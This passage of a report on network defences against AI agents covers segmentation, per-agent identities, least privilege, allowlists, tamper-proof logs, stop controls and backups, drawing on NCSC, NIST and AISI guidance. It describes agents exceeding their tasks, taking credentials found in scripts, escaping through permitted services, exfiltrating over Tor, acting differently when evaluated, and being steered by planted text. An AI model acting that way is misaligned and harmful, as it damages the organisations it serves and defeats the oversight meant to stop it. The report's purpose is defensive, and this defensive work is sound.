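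The October practices mainly concern the organisation whose agent misbehaves, and Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that these practices leave victims exposed. One measure in the NCSC's August advice would help victims. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to make their agents' activity easy to trace, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, so such a label might have saved days. But an agent trying to hide would not label its own traffic, so the organisation's network would have to add the label. Even this would fail if the agent attacked from another company's machine, as OpenAI's agents did.

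### Listing devices and agents

The table shows how the main defences affect the three ways in which an organisation could lose control of its network.

| Defence | Outside agent breaks in | Own agent exceeds its task | Planted text steers own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Limits its spread | Limits what it can reach | Limits what it can reach |
| Short-lived credentials | Make stolen credentials expire | Limit how long it has access | Limit how long it has access |
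| Least privilege | Limits what a stolen account can do | Blocks actions outside its permissions | Blocks actions outside its permissions |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Can cut it off from its operator or model | Keep it away from other organisations | Can stop it sending data to the attacker |
| Protected logs and stop controls | Help staff find it and shut it out | Let staff notice and stop it | Let staff notice and stop it |
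| Patching | Closes known flaws | Closes flaws it might exploit | Little effect |
| Offline backups | Restore what it destroys | Restore what it destroys | Restore what it destroys |

These defences all depend on knowing what is on the network, so an organisation needs to start with an inventory of devices and agents. The NCSC's summary of the joint guidance, reposted by New Business, lists what to settle before connecting an agent to real systems: who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

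The joint guidance also recommends a registry that the network enforces. Systems refuse access to any agent or key not in the registry, and administrators regularly compare it with the agents actually running. This comparison is necessary because employees also use AI tools that nobody has approved, which the NCSC calls shadow AI. An agent on an employee's laptop can be hard to find because it may act through the employee's own account.

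For devices, the NCSC recommends that organisations regularly probe their own systems from outside to see what is reachable from the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists this first among the eight measures in the November plan. A scan from inside the network can find cameras and door readers that contractors have connected without telling the IT department.

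### Dividing the network

Segmentation limits how many machines an intruder can attack from the first one. In an office with 33 machines, the number in Guan and colleagues' simulated network, an intruder on one machine can reach 32 others if every machine can connect to every other. If the machines are split into three closed groups of 11, the intruder can reach only 10 others, which is 69 per cent fewer. Guan and colleagues' worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, but it could have infected at most 11 if it had started inside one closed group.

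A shared management server can undo this protection. Suppose one of the 33 machines is a server that updates all the others. It needs connections in both directions with the 22 machines outside its own group, which adds 44 connections and brings the total to 374. That is still 65 per cent below the original number, but an intruder on any machine can now try to take over the server and, if that succeeds, reach every other machine. In the worst case, the network is as exposed as it was before the division.

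The organisation could give each group its own management server, or let administrators sign in to a shared server only from a dedicated computer. Requiring a second administrator to approve mass commands would make them harder to misuse, as it might have done at Stryker.

An AI agent with credentials in all three groups creates the same weakness, even if the groups aren't directly connected. In one hypothetical scenario in the joint guidance, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool used by a customer-support agent, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend using separate agents for different functions and controlling what passes between them. An office might use one agent for room bookings and another for invoices, and give neither access to the other's systems.

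### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The organisation's records then cannot show whether an employee or an agent deleted a file. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out NIST's ten principles for solving this problem. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel.

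Each agent would have a private key that proves its identity. When the agent starts a task, a central service checks the key and issues a credential that works on one system for a limited time, perhaps fifteen minutes. A copy left in a log or a script soon becomes useless. At MegaCorp, the agent on the backup server found an administrator's password in a script, and that attack would have failed if the password had expired.

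Short-lived credentials are much less effective against the agent that holds them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took nearly three actions a minute. At that speed, an agent could take about 45 actions in fifteen minutes, and PocketOS lost its database to a single action.

The NCSC suggests a way to keep credentials from the agent altogether. The agent sends its request without credentials to a proxy, a program between it and the other system. The proxy adds the credentials and forwards the request. Planted text then cannot make the agent reveal them, but it could still make the agent send a harmful request, so the proxy also needs rules about which requests to forward.

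NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet meet all ten principles. If a product an office already uses accepts only a permanent key, the office can at least avoid giving the same key to several agents.

### Permissions for each action

In another scenario from the joint guidance, a company uses an agent to install patches and lets it write to any file. A dishonest employee asks it to install a patch on every endpoint and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the employee is entitled to ask.

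Least privilege would give the agent permission to install patches but not to delete logs. This would not by itself stop the employee from using the agent to install or remove software without authority. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. To prevent this, the system has to check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

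The agencies recommend making this check for every request. In the customer-support scenario, the system checked the agent's permissions only at startup, so the attacker could use them long after the tool was compromised. The agencies also advise that an agent should never be able to change its own permissions.

NIST wants to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. Ordinary software applies fixed rules to decide whether to allow access, so a persuasive message to the model does not change the decision. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested often read a rule and then broke it. This separation would have helped because the payment system itself would have refused a payment with only one signature.

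### Limits on outgoing traffic

Many office firewalls keep intruders out but let computers inside connect to almost anything on the internet. For agents, the NCSC recommends blocking every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an approved list, known as an allowlist. If an agent needs broader internet access, a proxy can examine its traffic and ask a person to approve any connection outside the agreed limits.

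The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction. At the lowest, the agent can connect to anything. At the highest, it has no external network access, and its language model runs on the organisation's own equipment. Few offices could adopt the highest level, since most agents depend on a model that another company hosts. But an agent for room bookings could work with only two permitted destinations, the calendar service and the model.

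An agent can get out through a permitted destination, as OpenAI's test agents did through the package service. Organisations that use an allowlist therefore need to consider what each permitted service can connect to, and the NCSC advises them to consider everything an agent can reach indirectly.

### Logs and stop controls outside the agent's reach

If an agent can edit the record of its own actions, investigators cannot rely on that record. The joint guidance recommends giving agents no permission to write to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. A separate program can record each action as it passes through the network and store the record where even ordinary administrators cannot change it. The NCSC wants staff to be able to examine these records almost immediately as well as after an incident.

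Immediate monitoring proved useful on 28 July 2026, when an agent in one of AISI's tests acted against a real software project. AISI's monitoring system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related tests, but by then the agent had proposed a malicious change to the project's code. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying only on detection after the event would not be enough.

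Decoys can give an earlier warning. The NCSC's November plan includes honeytokens, such as false credentials placed where no legitimate user would look, which set off an alarm when anyone tries them. Honeytokens work against an organisation's own agents as well as intruders, so a false administrator's password on MegaCorp's backup server could have alerted staff before the agent found a real one. An agent may also waste time and attempts on the decoy.

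The NCSC says staff should always be able to "pull the plug" once they know something is wrong. Closing the agent's program may not be enough, because a script it has already started can keep running. Staff should also be able to cut the agent's connection to the language model, so that it cannot choose new steps, and its network access, so that scripts still running cannot reach other machines. They should cancel its credentials too, in case it has left copies elsewhere. These controls need to be on a system the agent cannot sign in to.

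The person on call must also be willing to use them, unlike the staff who let OpenAI's test run continue after the June alert. The NCSC says organisations should give named people the authority and an incentive to intervene. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours and letting agents work at night or at weekends only once the controls have proved effective. In the October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to hold drills and start or resume work only when their leaders are satisfied with the safeguards.

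Stop controls are least useful against an outside agent, which a victim can only shut out of its own network.

### Fast patching

Patching closes flaws before an agent can use them, but Verizon's 2026 breach report suggests that organisations are struggling to keep up. It found that they had patched only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38 per cent. The fall could mean that organisations were working more slowly, had more flaws to fix, or both. The report also found that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw. The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password, so patching could not have prevented the initial entry.

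A small IT department can treat some flaws as more urgent than others. The NCSC supports this with figures reported in Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. More than 40,000 flaws were added to the main public catalogue in 2025, but CISA's list of exploited flaws grew by only about 400, or 1 per cent of that number. Around 40 of those were zero-days, meaning attackers had used them before a fix was available. For most organisations, the NCSC considers installing available patches more important than worrying about zero-days.

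CISA's list is better for setting priorities than for early warning, as Operation Snowball showed. An office should therefore patch anything reachable from the internet as soon as a fix comes out, and use the list to decide what to patch next. Installing each patch on a few machines a few hours before the rest guards against a repeat of the CrowdStrike outage.

### Offline backups and practised recovery

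The joint guidance recommends that organisations test their incident response plans and be able to return an agent to an earlier, reliable version. It gives no advice on offline backups, which is a significant omission because restoring an earlier version of an agent does not restore any files the agent has deleted.

An offline backup is a copy on storage that the organisation disconnects from the network after copying. No credential can open it remotely, so neither an intruder nor the organisation's own agent can erase it. An organisation that backs up nightly can lose up to a day's work. It also needs several older copies, since an agent might corrupt records for a week before anyone notices.

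Practising a restore shows whether the backups work and how long recovery takes. If a console wipes 200 laptops and each takes a technician 45 minutes to restore, the job takes 150 hours, or nearly two weeks for two technicians. A firm that has worked this out in advance can decide whose laptops to restore first and arrange extra help. Staff also need the recovery keys, contact lists and instructions in a form they can read when every computer is down.

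### Evidence that the defences work

In tests against defended networks, GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network, where nobody responded to alerts, but Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Neither test removed one defence at a time, so the results cannot show how much segmentation alone would protect an office.

Evidence from real attacks supports starting with basic defences. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and helped with 337 of them. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, none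 of the uses of AI that the NCSC observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. These findings cover only attacks that someone noticed and reported, so they may underestimate methods that are harder to detect.

There is less evidence about how many organisations have these defences. Palo Alto Networks judged most of its customers' networks to be poorly segmented, though its measure was rough. In the UK, the number of certificates issued under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security, rose by almost 20 per cent in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Enrolment in the NCSC's free warning service rose by 52 per cent, but neither figure shows what share of organisations take part.

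Surveys add little. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 87 per cent of more than 1,500 security professionals said they were seeing more AI-driven threats, and few felt ready to stop them. Darktrace sells security products, and its respondents' impressions are hard to verify because a victim often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Neither this survey nor the British figures show how many organisations give each agent its own identity or could stop an agent within minutes.

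### Cost and lost usefulness

Dividing an existing network takes skilled work and may cut connections that the business needs. Round-the-clock monitoring is also expensive. Britain has set up a £2.4 million fund that gives smaller businesses 75 per cent off a new Cyber Essentials certificate, but the discount does not pay for rebuilding a network or employing someone to answer alerts at night. A small firm will usually get more by starting with cheaper measures, such as removing unused accounts, limiting agents' permissions and keeping a backup disconnected.

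A more basic objection is that the defences remove much of what makes an agent worth buying. Taken literally, the agencies' advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks would rule out an assistant that sorts email, because it has to read confidential messages. The agencies accept this loss, and want organisations to put resilience and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until standards and testing improve. They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent.

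The agencies' compromise is to start with narrow access and expand it as the agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but a good record on easy tasks is weak evidence about harder ones, and the agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated. Most of the agents in the accidents and experiments described earlier overstepped only when something blocked their work, so a better trial would include tasks the agent cannot finish within its permissions.

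Human approval also becomes less effective with overuse, because people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a NIST post, compares the problem to fatigue with login confirmations, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. If every action needed approval, an agent taking three actions a minute would generate 1,440 requests in an eight-hour day. If only 1 per cent did, there would be about 14, which a person could reasonably check.

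As one alternative, NIST describes a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions before the task begins and software stops the agent if it goes outside that range. The joint guidance similarly has the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

The agencies also propose that several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and that a person also approve the most serious ones. Agreement between agents is a weak safeguard if they all run on the same model or read the same planted text, because they may make the same mistake. An office would do better to check such actions with fixed rules where it can.

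Isolation is the main defence for equipment that nobody can patch. For example, an office can let an old door reader connect only to the door controller. If the reader also depends on its maker's online service, that connection has to stay open, and the office must either accept the risk or replace the reader.

### Using AI for defence

Attackers can use agents to find weaknesses quickly, so defenders could use them to find and fix the same weaknesses first. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and the NCSC include hardening systems and detecting threats among the areas where AI could help. In its pilot, the British government's Project DROMOS used advanced AI models to search government code and found hundreds of potential issues. That count does not show how many were real flaws or how many have since been fixed.

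Hugging Face used language models to detect the break-in by OpenAI's agents and to reconstruct it, which is evidence from a real attack that AI can help with detection and investigation. But the agents kept their access over a weekend, so automated detection did not by itself produce a fast response.

Letting an agent act on what it finds is harder. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon cites an observation that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker who crashes a server can try another, but a defender who crashes one may stop the company's sales. Before blocking a connection, a defender must know that nobody needs it, and must often persuade the people who might be affected.

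Chismon proposes rating each defensive action by risk and automating the safest first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the safest are often tasks in which the agent advises a person and changes nothing itself. He also wants research into proving that an action is safe. For example, an agent might analyse traffic records to find every route by which customers connect, so that the company could confidently close the others.

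A defensive agent with broad permissions reintroduces the risk it was meant to reduce. The patching agent in the joint guidance was a defensive tool. The agencies also describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The NCSC warns that tools for finding flaws may leak information or have too much access to live systems. For an office, it is safest to let a defensive agent read configurations and propose changes, but have a person or a tightly limited program make them.

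Britain's Cyber Shield is a five-year programme to build automated cyber defence on a national scale. The NCSC supplies the platform and data, and private companies build the tools. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC imagines some agents looking for weaknesses while others defend against them, without necessarily needing a person to intervene. The programme is too new to show whether this works. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most from AI-assisted defence, while those with old equipment and little money fall behind. Chismon advises organisations not to wait for Cyber Shield before improving their security in the traditional ways.
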